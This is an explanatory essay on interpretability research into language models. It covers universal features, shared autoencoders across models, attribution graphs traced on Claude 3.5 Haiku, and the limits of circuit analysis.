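These few neurons usually have clear meanings. For example, one fires when the previous token contains a comma, and another makes the model less likely to predict numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that universal neurons emerge early in training and mostly persist. Setting them to zero changed the model's predictions, while setting the other neurons to zero had little effect.

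The low percentage is compatible with universal features, because under superposition two models could represent the same features but spread them over their neurons differently. Researchers could look for the same neuron in InceptionV1 and another image network, but with language models it makes more sense to look for the same feature.

More recently, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained a single list of features for four models from different developers, Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion weights. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given feature is supposed to mean the same thing in all four. The shared list explained 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations on average, compared with 83.1% for separate autoencoders. The shared features' activations were 1.8 times as strongly correlated across models as those of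 features the researchers matched after training separate autoencoders.

Part of this agreement is a product of the training, which rewards features computed from one model for reconstructing the activations of the others. But the reward couldn't have worked so well if the models had little in common. Feature activations computed from Qwen3 explained 73.8% of the variance in Llama's activations, and those computed from Llama itself explained 78.5%. (In both cases, all four models had helped to select which features were active.)

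This is much stronger evidence than the anecdotes of 2020, but it concerns features rather than circuits. Gurnee and colleagues cite mixed results for circuits. Some components recur across language models, but small networks can learn different algorithms for the same task.

### Why the weights are harder to read

In InceptionV1, the grid of weights between two neurons in neighboring layers was the same for every image. In a language model, the strength of the connection between a feature at one word and a feature at another depends on the text as well as the weights, because attention draws information from different earlier positions in different texts.

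Another obstacle is that each layer adds its output to a running vector that all later layers read. A feature can therefore affect any feature in any later layer. If feature s adds the direction d to this vector, and feature t reads the vector using encoder weights e, then the direct connection between them has the strength

V = e · d

Ameisen and colleagues call the connection between two features a virtual weight. With millions of features in superposition, their directions can't all be at right angles, so almost every pair has some connection. Many of these connections never matter, because the two features are never active together. When they listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

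They got a more sensible list by taking into account which features are active together:

V · E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

Here aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the two features, and E is the average over many texts. With invented numbers, a connection of 0.5 between features that are never active together scores 0, while a connection of 0.1 scores 0.6 if the earlier feature's activation averages 6 when the later one is active. But the score also hides inhibition. If one feature always silences another, the two are never active together, so their connection scores 0 even though it is important.

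Reading the connections directly worked better on a narrow task. When Ameisen and colleagues considered only features active on sums of two numbers below 100, most of the connections made sense. For instance, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promote features for sums ending in 5.

### Tracing one prompt

For most purposes, Ameisen and colleagues therefore traced the connections on one prompt at a time instead of describing them for all texts. They first replaced the neurons with features, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a transcoder. An autoencoder reconstructs its own input, but a transcoder predicts a feed-forward stage's output from that stage's input, so its features can stand in for the stage's neurons. In their version, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of all later feed-forward stages.

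The replacement is imperfect. For a small 18-layer model, it chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. To study one prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make up the difference, and they hold attention fixed at the pattern the original model used. The input to any feature t is then just a sum over the earlier features and other sources:

input to t = Σ aₛwₛₜ

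where aₛ is the activation of source s on this prompt and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to t. The result is an attribution graph, with features as points and the products aₛwₛₜ as arrows. A program removes the points and arrows that contribute least to the model's answer. People label the remaining features using text examples, promoted tokens and the features' connections. The text examples do the job that optimized pictures did in the circuits of InceptionV1.

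Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". After they had grouped similar features, the main paths were:

- "Dallas" → "Texas" → "say Austin"
- "capital" → "say a capital" → "say Austin"

There was also evidence of a shortcut that skips the Texas step. Each arrow's value is the activation of the feature it starts from multiplied by the strength of the connection. In an example with invented numbers, "Texas" has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to "say Austin", "say a capital" has an activation of 3 and a connection of 1, and "Dallas" has an activation of 2 and a direct connection of 0.25. The input to "say Austin" is then 2 + 3 + 0.5 = 5.5, and "Texas" accounts for 2 of it.

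The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on the original model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made it answer with something other than a capital. When the researchers inhibited "Texas" and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step for the state.

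Anyone can now make such graphs for several open models, because Anthropic released the code with *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) and Neuronpedia hosts an interface for it.

### How far the graphs can be trusted

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A major reason for failures is that the method holds attention patterns fixed. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt". The graphs also omit inactive features, although a model may answer a question because something has suppressed its "can't answer" features.

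The replacement model can also reach the right answer differently than the original model does. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers.

A graph for one prompt also shows little about how the model handles a whole task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined this in five language models on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of units with the largest estimated effect on the answer. They defined the task's circuit as the units selected in at least half of the examples.

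They then measured each circuit's consistency and specificity. A circuit is consistent if it covers most of the units that matter on a single example. It is specific if removing it harms its own task more than removing other tasks' circuits does.

| Units | Share of an example's units covered (median) | Extra loss of accuracy on the circuit's own task |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward stages and attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention stage) | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
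| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of large components were consistent mainly because they contained much the same components for every task. Circuits made of neurons were specific, but few of their neurons recurred from one example to the next. Li and Subramani tested sparse-autoencoder features on Gemma 2 2B and got results much like those for neurons, with only slightly more consistency.

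The choice of method also made a large difference to which components were included in a circuit. Two ways of estimating the effects produced circuits for the same task that shared only 23% of their combined components, while circuits for two different tasks shared 56% when the same method produced both.

Li and Subramani didn't test attribution graphs, and a graph can be right about its own prompt even if consistency across prompts is low. Feature splitting may also explain some of the low consistency. If no feature is active on all twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", the circuits for those prompts will differ even if the model does essentially the same thing each time. Researchers who make attribution graphs handle this by grouping related features, but they group them by hand to suit the prompt.

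### Families of features without rotation

When the Circuits team rotated a photograph, the activation moved from one curve detector to the next, which helped confirm what the detectors do. A computer can rotate any image exactly, so the team knew in advance how the detectors should respond. No equivalent operation works on every text.

The closest parallel to equivariance in language models involves translation. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they labeled as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. Other features had a separate version for each language, such as those that respond to an opening quotation mark in French or in Chinese. The researchers call the shared features language-invariant. They call the others language-equivariant because translating the text replaces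 one feature with its counterpart, and curve detectors are equivariant in the same sense.

As with rotation, this makes testable predictions. When the researchers replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was prompted in. Replacing the features that identify the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The analogy is imperfect, because English seems to be the default. The shared features for "large" often promote the English word more strongly than its translations.

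Arithmetic has a more regular structure than most subjects, and it provides a more exact family of features because changing a digit has a known result. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 also fires in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume is from 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

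### Studying single features closely

The Circuits team spent months studying one family of neurons, and language-model researchers still examine a few features in great detail. Besides the Arabic-script feature, Bricken and colleagues did this for features that respond to Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, and they checked whether another model had each of them.

Close study can catch mistakes people make when they label features from text examples on a dashboard. Ameisen and colleagues could test their addition features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and they found they had mislabeled several. For instance, they had labeled a feature for adding 6 and 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5, because of the text that followed. They expect such mistakes to be much worse for subjects like a model's many reasons for refusing a request, where nobody can list every case.

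Features chosen by hand may not resemble the rest, as the researchers themselves acknowledge. Bricken and colleagues say they picked features that were easy to analyze, and Lindsey and colleagues call their cases a biased sample. Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest what such a sample might leave out. Substrings, or fragments of words, appeared in the automatic explanations for 38.9% of the unstable features but 11.3% of the stable ones. Someone looking for interesting features would probably pass over most of these substring features.

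Even well-known features can be hard to interpret precisely. Anthropic's interpretability team had Claude rate 160,000 text snippets for relevance to each of four concepts, including the Golden Gate Bridge, to measure how often the matching features fire when the concept is present. The bridge came up too rarely to give a result, and the other three features didn't fit their labels perfectly.

How much the objection matters depends on the claim. One thoroughly tested feature is enough to show that a model *can* represent Arabic script as a direction, but not that most of its features are equally clear. Testing the broader claim requires random samples, such as the 162 features and neurons that Jermyn rated blind. However, a rating is a much weaker test than months of experiments. Researchers could address both problems by choosing a few features at random and studying them as closely as the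 curve detectors, but they might spend much of that time on features that respond to fragments of words.
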